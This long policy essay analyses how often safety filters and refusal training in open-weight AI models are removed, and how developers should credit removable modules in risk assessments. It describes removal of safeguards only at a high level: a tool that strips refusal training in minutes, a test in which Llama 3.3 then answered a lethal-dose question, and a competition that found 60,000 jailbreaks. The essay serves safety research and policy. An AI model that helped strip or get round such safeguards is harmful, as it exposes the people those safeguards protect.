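Refusal training is a different kind of safeguard, and there are much better counts of how often people undo it. People who make uncensored variants usually publish and label them, so researchers can search for them. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for variants published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used a language model to sort the results.

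| What was counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models, all methods | 3,471 | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| Models altered by one particular method | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | 2026 | WXXI News |
| Models made with one particular tool | Over 3,500 | Late 2025 to 2026 | The tool's author, in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* |
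| Downloads of models made with that tool | 13 million | Late 2025 to 2026 | The tool's author, in The Irish Times |

These numbers agree only loosely. The 6,000 in NPR's story probably include compressed copies, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals of every kind up to March. The tool author's figure of 3,500 is harder to reconcile, and he has an interest in a high number. According to 10a Labs, people published about 338 original uncensored models a month in the four and a half months after the tool's release, and the tool accounted for a little over half of them, or roughly 800 in total. The author's total may include copies, or production may have grown very fast in the spring.

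All the counts show rapid growth. In the 22 months before the tool's release, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month, so the later rate is nearly four times as high. The tool automated work that had required an understanding of how language models are built. The Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times republished, used it to remove the refusal training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. This was one test on one model, but 10a Labs' monthly figures suggest that many other people have removed refusal training as easily.

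10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models, 61% of whom published only one. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, which run easily on ordinary computers. The firm also found 1,643 GitHub projects that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. People began creating these projects faster in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, as ready-to-run copies became easier to obtain. Convenience seems to have mattered more to this growth than the number of models available.

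The uncensored variants show that many people want a model that doesn't refuse and will make some effort to get one, but they don't provide a removal rate for safeguard modules. 10a Labs counted changes to the refusal behaviour in the weights "rather than external filters or classifiers". Its figures therefore leave out people who run an unmodified Llama model without Llama Guard, but include firms that run an uncensored variant with a guard model added.

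Refusal training is there by default, but someone has to add a module such as Llama Guard. Downloading an uncensored variant is therefore a sign that the user wanted a model that refuses less. Running Llama without Llama Guard may show only that the user followed the instructions, and it leaves no file for researchers to find.

None of these counts includes people who kept the original model. At the monthly rate that Casper and colleagues report, OpenAI's unmodified gpt-oss-120b alone would reach about 18 million downloads in six months, while the tool author claims 13 million over a similar period for all the models made with his tool. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, but the comparison makes it harder to conclude from the 13 million that most users want safeguards removed.

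### Users who never try

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and describes highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern. It does not estimate how many users this is, and the claim covers refusal training and filters together.

The part about skill quickly became outdated. It was reasonable when removing refusal training took an expert, but the Financial Times did it in less than ten minutes, and a user who downloads a finished variant needs no such skill. Skill matters even less for modules. Some models come without one, so there is nothing to remove, and some software, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, has a documented switch for turning the module off, which is no harder to use than any other option.

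The claim about incentive is better supported. Most people who ask for a recipe or a picture of a lighthouse seldom encounter a filter and have little reason to think about it. The evidence that many people want to remove safeguards comes from sites and search terms chosen because they attract such people. Server scans don't select for them, and SentinelLABS found explicit "uncensored" instructions on only about one machine in 870. That figure is a minimum, and some of the other machines probably ran uncensored variants, which need no such instructions. It still gives weak support to the view that most users leave the safeguards in place.

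According to the same report, taking a harmful model down from a hosting site significantly hinders casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the image models in their collection were still available through an archive site after the original site had banned them.

### Why people do without a filter

The people who decide against a filter have several motives, and no study says how common each of them is.

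False alarms annoy people who want nothing unsafe. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, 1.76% of the total, including some for the term "System Clock". Some of the blocks were correct, because the test also included obscene words. At that rate, a person who makes 50 pictures in an evening would lose about one, which a hobbyist can tolerate. An artist who paints nudes or a researcher who works with chest X-rays would lose a much larger share and probably would not tolerate it. Replicate gives false alarms as a reason to let programmers turn its checker off.

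Saving memory is a stronger reason to leave out a filter for language models than for image generators. The Stable Diffusion checker needs little memory compared with the image generator, so probably few people removed it to save space. On the Ollama machines that SentinelLABS scanned, the most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, about the size of Llama Guard 4, and 72% of the compressed models used a strong form of compression that people choose when memory is short. For many of these users, a full-size guard would take up at least as much memory as the model it guarded. Smaller guards exist, but users have to know about them.

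Other users want the content that the filter blocks. Sexual images are by far the largest category in Wang and colleagues' collection, and voting data from *GenAI Arena* suggests that the demand isn't confined to specialist sites. *GenAI Arena* kept only 1,700 of about 4,300 votes on text-to-image generation after filtering the prompts with Llama Guard. Prompts flagged as sexual accounted for 86% of the discarded votes, or about half of all votes. Some of these were surely false alarms, and a few enthusiasts can cast many votes. The same filter removed only about 100 of 1,200 votes on video generation, so the share varies greatly by task.

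Some people who want blocked content do not intend harm. 10a Labs classified 25% of the GitHub projects with uncensored language models as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police could use them to simulate attacks. NPR also found people using them for pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked one about explosives.

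Some people object to the restrictions themselves. The removal tool's author told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". A person with this view might remove a filter even if it had never blocked anything they wanted.

The motives are difficult to separate. A user who wants sexual pictures may complain about false alarms because that is a more respectable reason, and an artist may have both reasons. Even so, users with different motives would respond differently to changes in the filter. A more accurate filter might win back the user whose X-rays turned black, and a smaller one might suit the user who is short of memory, but neither would change the mind of someone who wants the blocked content.

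### In what sense removal is "routine"

Writers on open-weight models often treat removing the filters as routine. Running without a filter is certainly routine for some widely used models, such as Stable Diffusion XL and Llama 4, because their standard instructions don't include one. It is also very probably the norm among people who make sexual images with open models, because a working filter would block those images.

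Open-weight models routinely run without their safeguard modules, but the evidence does not show that users routinely remove them. Removal is easy, and some people certainly do it, but nobody appears to have measured whether 2% or 80% of those who receive a working filter remove it.

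## Whom a removable module protects, and whether a risk assessment should count it

The importance of the unknown removal rate depends on who is using the model. A deployer that runs a filter on its own server protects its customers even if other people remove the filter from their own copies. A casual user who keeps a program's default settings has a filter only if the program came with one. A person intent on misuse has a reason to switch the filter off or look for a copy without one.

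These groups are hard to tell apart. François and colleagues point out that a user's intent is difficult to discern and may change, so they also consider the user's ability. Someone who wants to misuse a model but never changes a setting gets the same protection as any other casual user.

### How many harmful attempts get through

A simple model shows how different the three cases are. Let N be the number of harmful attempts, meaning requests whose answers would do harm, whether or not the person intends it. Let r be the share of attempts made without the module, and d the module's recall. The number that get through is:

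N × [r + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

Nothing checks the share r, so all of it gets through. The module checks the remaining 1 − r and catches a share d of that, so the number it stops is N × (1 − r) × d.

The table uses invented numbers and the same module throughout.

| User | Attempts (N) | Share without the module (r) | Recall (d) | Get through | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's customers | 10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
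| Casual users | 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
| Determined users | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 984 | 16 |

Casual users make 100,000 attempts, 20,000 of them without the module. The module checks the other 80,000 and misses 16,000, so 36,000 attempts go unblocked. Determined users make 1,000 attempts, 980 of them without the module. The module misses 4 of the remaining 20, so 984 go unblocked.

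Improving the filter would stop few additional attempts by determined users, since even perfect recall would stop only 20 instead of 16. Either raising recall from 0.8 to 0.9 or cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1 would stop another 8,000 attempts by casual users.

The standard instructions for many current models don't include a filter, so r, the share of attempts made without one, could be far higher than 0.2 even among people who have never thought about filters. At r = 0.9, the ordinary module would stop only 8,000 of the 100,000 casual attempts, and a perfect one would stop 10,000. Turning the ordinary module on by default, so that r fell to 0.2, would stop 64,000.

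Attempts also differ in how much harm they do. The next table combines the two groups, on the assumption that a successful determined attempt does h times as much harm as a successful casual one.

| h | Total harm without any module | Harm prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 64,016 | 63% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 65,600 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10,100,000 | 224,000 | 2% |

Someone worried mainly about insulting or sexual output might set h near 1, while someone worried about biological weapons would set it far above 10,000, so the two could agree on every fact about the filter and still disagree about whether it matters.

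### What the model leaves out

People move between the groups, which the formula treats as fixed. A casual user who gets a black square may give up, reword the prompt or look for an unfiltered copy. If people retry a quarter of the 64,000 blocked casual attempts on such a copy, another 16,000 get through, and the total rises from 36,000 to 52,000. False alarms can have the same effect, because a person who switches the filter off after it blocks a harmless picture has no filter the next time a request is harmful.

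The formula also assumes that recall, d, is the same for everyone. It will be lower for people trying to get past the filter, and they can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being caught, the filter has a 51% chance (0.8³) of catching three in a row and an 11% chance of catching ten. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter may catch every version of one request, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will get through more often than independent attempts would.

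The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agreed list of priorities for AI safety research, cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 hosted AI products. It adds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes. The deployer of a hosted system can also close an account after several flagged prompts, a backup that a filter on a private computer lacks.

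The quantity r is the share of harmful attempts made without the filter, not the share of people who have removed it. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have removed the filter and make 100 harmful attempts each, while the other 950 make one each. Then r is 84%, although only 5% of people have removed the filter. A survey showing that removal is rare is therefore weak evidence about how many harmful requests go unchecked.

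Finally, an answer that gets through may be useless, because a small model may comply with a dangerous request and get it wrong. The formula counts that as a success, so it overstates the harm from requests that need real expertise. It is more accurate for insults or sexual images, where the output itself does the harm.

### The case for shipping a module

François and colleagues make the fullest case for open safety filters. Their case covers unintentional harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, but not attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries. They argue that the debate about open models has focused on malicious people and neglected casual abuse, careless deployment and mistakes by well-meaning developers, which they think account for many of the most pressing risks.

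One argument for adjustable filters starts from the premise that nobody can judge a system safe without knowing what it is for. A school and a hospital accept different harms, so the organisation that builds the service has to set the rules and needs a filter it can change. Meta's advice that developers filter by their own content rules rests on much the same idea.

A deployer with its own copy of the filter can also test it properly. François and colleagues give the example of average precision, which summarises a filter's performance over all thresholds. Calculating it requires the filter's probability scores, which some commercial services do not provide. The deployer can read these scores from its own copy and run the filter on its own traffic to find out, for instance, whether it is harsher on one language. Researchers found this kind of fault in Perspective API, Google's hosted service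 for rating the toxicity of comments, which blocked more content in German than in other languages.

A local copy doesn't change unless the deployer changes it, so a provider's update can't suddenly disrupt a working service, but improvements don't arrive automatically either.

François and colleagues suggest running a small guard model, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, in real time, and a slower, larger one, such as the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, on stored material. The larger guard can clean training data or search old conversations for things the smaller one missed. These uses don't depend on which language model the deployer runs.

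Separate modules also help when developers weaken a model's refusal training by accident, which can happen when they retrain an open-weight model for a particular job, such as drafting legal documents. Dombrowski and colleagues test this case because a well-meaning developer might then publish the weakened model or offer it as a service. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warn that standard tests often fail to detect the change. A guard model has its own weights, so retraining the main model does not change it.

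Publishing a safety filter can also help attackers. Someone who downloads the guard model that a deployer uses can practise on it in private, as often as necessary, and then use the successful prompts against the deployer's service. Bengio and colleagues note a similar danger with open-weight models in general, which can help people find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The history of security software still seems to favour publishing filters. François and colleagues quote staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who argue from that history that publishing tools usually helps defenders more than attackers, and a safety filter has fewer offensive uses than many security tools.

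Filters can also cause harm. Early versions of Perspective API rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because these words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Even a correct block can harm a person in crisis who gets only a stock refusal.

The available modules also left large gaps. Of the 20 filters that François and colleagues compared in a report last updated in April 2025, 13 handled only English. The gap was worse for child sexual abuse material. The main detection tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known images, so they miss newly generated ones, and access to the tools often requires permission. Detecting new images requires a classifier, but laws against possessing such material make it hard to share data for training or testing one.

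François and colleagues' report has authors from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind, which publish or host open models and benefit if people see openness as compatible with safety. Other authors come from universities and industry critics such as the AI Now Institute. The practical claims, such as what a deployer can do with a filter's scores, don't depend on who makes them. But the claim that accidents and casual abuse make up many of the most pressing risks needs evidence, and nobody has compared the totals.

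### The case against relying on one

Casper and colleagues call filters "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", and they state that strategies outside their catalogue may still be crucial. They leave filters out because the catalogue covers unsolved research problems specific to open weights, and a better filter would help hosted services just as much.

Dombrowski and colleagues, who focus on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, also see no role for filters against a malicious user who holds the weights, but they expect responsible developers to make a model safe both "by default" and under hostile pressure. A module can help make a model safe by default but adds almost nothing under hostile pressure.

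The Singapore Consensus makes the same division within one document. In the section on open-weight models, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that people can "trivially" disable external safeguards such as content filters. In the section on controlling systems in use, they recommend monitoring, giving the example of a chatbot company that filters answers before customers see them. The two passages are consistent because the chatbot company controls the computer that runs the model, while the publisher of open weights does not.

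This agreement among critics is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann were lead writers of the Singapore Consensus and also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper, and Yoshua Bengio contributed to both. But the claim needs little independent confirmation, since anyone who controls a program can change it.

Most of the apparent dispute therefore arises because François and colleagues are describing casual users and deployers, while the critics are describing determined users. Both sides could accept every row of the first table. They do differ over which group deserves more attention. That depends on h, the relative harm of a determined attempt, and on the size of each group, so better measurements of filters would not settle it.

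### Testing a model with and without its filter

Measuring d in practice requires results for the same model with the filter on and off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports both when comparing R1 with other companies' models. The filter in this case is the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs around the model in its official service.

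The other companies' results reflect any safeguards in the model and any filters the company runs around it, so R1 with risk control is the fair comparison with a competitor's hosted service. R1 without risk control, which scores worse, is closer to what a person gets by downloading the weights and running them alone. Quoting only one of the two figures would mislead either people who download the model or customers of DeepSeek's own service.

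Such a pair of results gives a rough estimate of recall. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of test prompts without the filter and to 2% with it, the filter stopped 80% of the unsafe answers:

d = 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.8

These numbers are invented. The estimate holds only for the prompts in the test, and it has to be read alongside the false positive rate, because a filter that blocked everything would have a d of 1. It also applies to only one filter. Someone who downloads R1 and adds Llama Guard can't assume that the figure DeepSeek measured for its own system still applies.

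Meta's combined tests of Llama 4 and Llama Guard 3 give no way to work out how much the guard contributed.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure a related quantity, the safety gap, which is how much a model's effective dangerous capability rises when its safeguards are removed. They estimate that capability by multiplying how often the model complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers test questions on hazardous subjects. The gap grew with model size across the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested, which had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed refusal training, not separate filters.

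The same arithmetic works for a module. Suppose a model answers 70% of the hazard questions correctly and, without a filter, complies with 90% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is the product, 0.63. A filter that blocks 80% of the dangerous answers lowers this to about 0.13, leaving a gap of 0.50 between the filtered and unfiltered model. A filter that blocks 95% lowers it to 0.03 and widens the gap to 0.60, but a person who removes either filter still has a model at 0.63. A developer who reports only the filtered result can therefore show steady progress while the risk from determined users stays the same.

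### What OpenAI, Meta and the EU assume

Before releasing a model, a developer may carry out a risk assessment, estimating the harm the model could enable and deciding whether that harm is acceptable. A safeguard gets credit if the developer lowers the estimate because of it.

OpenAI did not count removable safeguards when it tested gpt-oss for severe misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI adversarially retrained versions of the model and reported that these versions did not reach OpenAI's "high" capability thresholds. This kind of result doesn't depend on whether users keep the refusal training or run a filter, because the tested model already has the changes a hostile user would make. For ordinary use, OpenAI told developers that they might need to add their own safeguards.

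OpenAI's test shows only what the company's staff achieved with the methods they had in 2025, and someone with better methods may get further with the same weights. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. They also report that testing open-weight models under malicious retraining was still uncommon in July 2026.

It is much harder to tell what Meta assumes. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. As far as they knew, Meta had not tried to remove the safeguards before testing. Outsiders therefore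 can't say whether Meta counted Llama Guard's protection when it decided to release Llama 4. In Meta's published tests for common uses, the guard checked every prompt and answer, which amounts to assuming that r is zero. That assumption is reasonable for a careful deployer but not for people who follow the starter instructions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it advises all developers of general-purpose models, open or closed, to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the emphasis for these models is on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks.

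A shipped filter fits awkwardly into this scheme because the developer builds it before release, but it protects people only if users run it after release, when the developer can no longer check. Given the emphasis that Özcan and colleagues describe, a developer could reasonably present a filter as a tool for deployers, document what it covers and how often it fails, and state that the model's safety doesn't depend on it. Presenting the filter as the main safeguard against misuse would assume that users run it, which the developer can't monitor.

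The Code could eventually produce evidence about r. Bengio and colleagues report that its signatories, which include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office. If these reports recorded whether a filter was running, regulators would begin to learn how often serious harm involves a missing filter. Bengio and colleagues do not name Meta as a signatory.

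### Testing a rule for giving credit

These practices suggest that a developer's risk assessment should give a removable module no credit against determined misuse and some credit against accidental harm.

The first part of the rule works well for severe misuse. In the invented example, the module stops 1.6% of determined attempts. If ten capable people each make one attempt, the module has a 15% chance of stopping at least one of them (1 − 0.984¹⁰) and practically no chance of stopping all ten. Where a single success would be a disaster, counting the module at 1.6% leads to the same decision as counting it at zero.

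The deployer is an exception, because it controls the computer the filter runs on. A company that offers an open-weight model through its website can count its filter against hostile customers as well as careless ones, using a recall figure from tests with hostile prompts. But the filter should count this way in the deployer's assessment of its own service, not the developer's assessment of the model. The developer can't assume that someone blocked by one website won't download the weights or find another website with no filter.

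"Some credit" against accidents is too vague to use. The formula gives a figure of (1 − r) × d, which varies greatly with the default settings. The next table uses invented values of r and, for d, the recall that Meta reported for Llama Guard 4, which was 69% for English and 43% for seven other languages.

| How the module ships | r | Harmful answers stopped, English | Harmful answers stopped, other languages |
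|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 0.10 | 62% | 39% |
| Separate download | 0.95 | 3% | 2% |

A developer who publishes a good filter on a separate page and leaves it out of the starter instructions should get a credit of about 3% in a risk assessment, if the invented share of users who run the filter is roughly right. Improving the filter would help little until more people ran it.

The protection a module provides also shrinks with time, because other programmers soon adapt the weights to software that may have no filter. If the share of harmful attempts made without the filter, r, rises from 0.2 at release to 0.6 two years later, a module with a recall of 0.8 goes from stopping 64% of harmful attempts to stopping 32%. An assessment based on the official software in the first week will overstate the protection over the model's lifetime.

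Content filters cannot prevent some accidents. François and colleagues describe speech-to-text tools that inserted invented material into patients' records, including racial commentary, violent language and medical treatments that never took place. A filter might flag the violent language, but it would probably pass an invented prescription because the wording isn't offensive. For harms like this, d is close to zero even if everyone runs the module, so the developer should give the module no credit in its risk assessment.

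Casual misuse doesn't fit neatly into either half of the rule. Suppose a teenager asks an image program for a nude picture of a classmate. The request is deliberate and the harm to the classmate may be serious, but the teenager might give up when the filter returns a black square, or might go to a website with no filter. If many casual users lack the incentive to look for an unfiltered copy, the assessment should give the module some credit. A cautious assessor would count only the blocked attempts that people don't retry elsewhere, and would need evidence of how many there are.

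If a developer averages casual and determined users together, the module's effect on casual users can hide how little it does to stop determined ones. In the first row of the harm table, the module prevents 63% of all harm, and a developer could quote that figure to justify releasing a more capable model. The extra capability would mostly benefit determined users, whom the module barely affects. Developers can avoid this by estimating the effect on each group separately.

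Giving a filter too little credit could also do harm, because a developer may decide not to spend money building, testing and maintaining a filter that its assessment never counts. François and colleagues identify reputation as a main reason for adopting safety measures where regulation is unsettled, and a developer gains little reputation from a module that assessors ignore. The assessment could list the module separately, with the results for the weights alone, the results with the module running, and the share of users the developer expects to run it. DeepSeek's comparison already includes the first two. Having to publish the third would give a developer a reason to put the filter in the starter instructions.

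## Whether a removable module suppresses a capability, withholds it, or does neither

A developer that lists a filter separately in its risk assessment still has to describe what the filter does. The developer might claim to have "suppressed" or "withheld" an image generator's ability to make sexual pictures. Either word is a claim about the model that users download, but a filter they can leave out does not change that model.

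### Two definitions and two tests

"Withhold" and "suppress" seem to have no standard definitions for open-weight models, so the definitions here are proposals. A developer withholds a capability by leaving out something it needs, such as a part of the model or the training data that would have taught it, so that users lack the capability. A developer suppresses a capability by changing the weights before release so that they still contain the capability but make it harder to elicit.

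The nearest published definitions come from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish "targeted removal" of the effect of training data from "targeted suppression" of content in a model's outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, makes much the same distinction. Both papers use "suppression" more broadly than the definition above, because they include methods that don't change the model's weights.

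Another published classification fits removable filters better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards for open-weight models into those that restrict access to an existing capability, those that remove it after the main training, and those that prevent it from developing. Its example of the first group is a safety classifier.

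Two tests help to apply the proposed definitions:

1. Deletion: if someone takes the safeguard away, are the remaining weights the ones the developer would have released without it?
2. Rebuilding: must the user obtain or train something that supplies the capability?

The word "supplies" matters in the second test because users often undo refusal training with a little more training of their own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples can't contain the missing knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

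| Safeguard | Are the remaining weights the same? | Must the user supply the capability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Yes | No | Neither |
| Llama Guard beside Llama 4 | Yes | No | Neither |
| Refusal training | No | No | Suppressed |
| Successful filtering of training data | No | Yes | Withheld |

Deleting the Stable Diffusion safety checker leaves the text encoder, generator and autoencoder unchanged. They produce the same images as before, because the checker receives an image only after they have finished it. Llama Guard was never among Llama 4's files, so leaving it out doesn't change the model either. Under these definitions, neither module suppresses or withholds a capability, and the user controls whether each one runs.

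The deletion test has to compare the same trained model with and without the module, because a developer without a filter might have trained its model differently. Stability AI, for example, dropped the checker from the standard setup of Stable Diffusion 2 and filtered the training data instead.

A filter also differs from withholding because it adds information to a release instead of removing it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter meant to block pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, probably because its developers trained it on pictures of him. A company could remove every trace of the character from its generator and still ship information about him in the filter.

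### If the release is the whole pipeline

The best argument that a removable module does suppress or withhold a capability is that nobody uses weights alone, so any statement about what a model can do assumes some software to run it. The first Stable Diffusion came in a pipeline that included the safety checker. Someone who installed that pipeline, asked for a nude picture and received a black square could reasonably say that the product suppressed the picture.

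Bogen and colleagues' definition supports this reading. They divide output suppression into methods that modify the model and methods, such as output filters, that modify the system around it. However, they add that arguably neither group has anything to do with unlearning, and that both resemble the training that shapes a model's general behaviour.

Under the pipeline reading, a filter that is on by default suppresses what the pipeline shows. This fits the first Stable Diffusion and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 as their developers shipped them, but not Llama 4. Its standard instructions load no guard, so Llama Guard suppresses nothing by default.

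But if changing the software changes what has been released, as the pipeline reading holds, the same weights would have a suppressed capability in one program and an unsuppressed one in another. A user could then remove the suppression without changing the weights. The weights reading avoids this problem because it describes the one part that every copy shares.

A developer that claims to have suppressed sexual pictures in the pipeline can support the claim by testing the pipeline with its filter running. If it claims to have suppressed them in the model itself, it has to test the weights without the filter.

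The choice can also matter legally. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a statute required a company to remove someone's data from a training set, suppressing the data in the model's outputs would probably not comply. Under other laws, a change to the model or the system might be enough. They give child sexual abuse material in the training data as a case where removal may be necessary. A filter on the generated images leaves the model trained on that material.

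The pipeline reading correctly describes the position of a deployer's customers, who can reach only the pipeline, but the weights reading is more informative for someone who has downloaded the files.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering while the picture forms

*Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, describes a safeguard for Stable Diffusion that steers the image away from unwanted content while the model is generating it. The method neither adds a separate filter nor changes the weights.

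At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once without the prompt (ε₀) and once with it (εₚ). It then exaggerates the difference between the two by a factor s, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, ε_c, for a text that lists unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use. The combined estimate is:

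ε = ε₀ + s(εₚ − ε₀ − γ), where γ = μ(ε_c − ε₀)

Each estimate is a long list of numbers, and the method handles each entry separately. The scale μ is zero wherever εₚ exceeds ε_c by at least a set threshold, so the method does not change those entries.

The table works through two entries with invented estimates, s = 7.5, a threshold of 0.01 and μ = 1 wherever the steering applies.

| | ε₀ | εₚ | ε_c | εₚ − ε_c | Result without steering | Result with steering |
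|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.60 | −0.65 |
| Entry 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

In the first entry, the steering reverses the direction in which the prompt was pushing the picture, while in the second it does nothing. The method also takes effect only after the first few steps, so that the picture keeps its overall composition.

Safe Latent Diffusion steers image generation without an outside classifier or further training. Schramowski and colleagues write that it "removes and suppresses" inappropriate parts of an image. That is accurate for the image, but the weights are the same with or without the steering, and a user who turns it off needs nothing else to get the original behaviour. On both tests, it is another gate that the user operates. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents the steering strength as an ordinary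 option that users can turn down or off. Hugging Face no longer tests or maintains this pipeline, which also includes a separate safety checker.

Unlike a filter, the method relies on what the generator has learned about the unwanted concepts, so it works only if the capability is present. A model that had never learned what violence looks like would have no useful estimate to steer away from.

### A watermark in the weights

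A watermark is a hidden signal that lets others detect where a picture came from. If a separate step in the pipeline adds the signal, a user can skip that step, just as they can skip the safety checker. Casper and colleagues contrast such methods, which users can disable, with watermarks that developers train into the weights.

Suppose a developer trains the image decoder, the part of the autoencoder that produces the final pixels, to mark every picture with the signal. There is no module to delete, and the decoder's weights differ from those the developer would otherwise have released. The developer has therefore suppressed an unusual capability, the ability to make unmarked pictures.

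The rebuilding test gives a less definite answer. If users can remove the mark by altering the decoder they have, the ability was suppressed. If they need a different decoder to get unmarked pictures, the developer has also withheld a part. Tse and colleagues report that users can remove or bypass labelling built into the weights, for instance by further training, so it is safer to call the ability suppressed.

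### Weights that need a key

Some researchers want to publish weights that users can run, or modify, only with a secret key. Under the definitions, this is withholding, because the user has to obtain something the developer kept. What the developer withholds depends on the design. If anyone can run the model but needs the key to modify it, the developer has withheld the ability to adapt it, including by retraining away its refusals.

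*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a method that locks a model so that an unauthorised user gets almost random results, and confines every authorised update to the key. Earlier locks tended to fail when the owner trained the model further, because the training changed the weights that the lock depended on. With the new method, authorised training worked as well as unrestricted training on every model tested. Extending the method to large language models remains future work.

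If a model is decrypted on the user's computer, the user may be able to copy the decrypted weights. Some designs try to prevent this by managing the keys inside the graphics processor. Tse and colleagues call this kind of encryption promising in concept but report that nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of the most advanced models. Another approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues write that, in practice, it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model is at least 200 times that size.

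Casper and colleagues don't count releases that use a key as open-weight in the usual sense, because the user can't run the full model independently.

### Filters on the developer's own servers

A developer can publish a model's weights but keep its best filter for its own service, as DeepSeek did with R1 and its "risk control system". Downloaded copies don't include that filter, so users can't remove it. The weights are complete, and users need nothing else to use any of the model's capabilities.

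A developer who releases a model's weights without its safety filter has withheld the safeguard. Descriptions of such a release therefore need to specify what was withheld, because withholding a filter leaves people without protection, whereas withholding a capability protects them from it. Careful deployers lose the most, since they have to find or build a substitute, while someone intent on misuse would not have run the filter anyway.

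With a fully hosted model, the provider keeps both the weights and the filter. Customers using the hosted version of FLUX.1 Kontext, which NVIDIA's page describes, can't remove its filters for abusive images. The model can still make such images, though, so Black Forest Labs has restricted access to the ability rather than withheld it. If a prompt gets past the filter, the customer may receive the picture without having obtained or trained anything.

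What the company has withheld is the weights, and this is why the customer can't open the gate.

### Leaving out a module to withhold a capability

A developer can also withhold a capability by putting it in a removable module. Researchers have trained models so that knowledge of a chosen subject is concentrated in a small subset of the parameters, which the developer can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this has an advantage over filtering the training data, because one training run can produce two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

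A user who runs a model without its safety filter can do more than the developer intended, whereas a user without the capability module lacks that capability until they obtain or retrain the module. Tse and colleagues caution that researchers have demonstrated this modular approach only at small scale.

A withheld part of a model can still be easy to replace. A developer can publish most of a model and run the remaining layers on its own server, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions.

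### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The strongest evidence that filtering training data withholds a capability comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which compares 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered data left out documents related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final training stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

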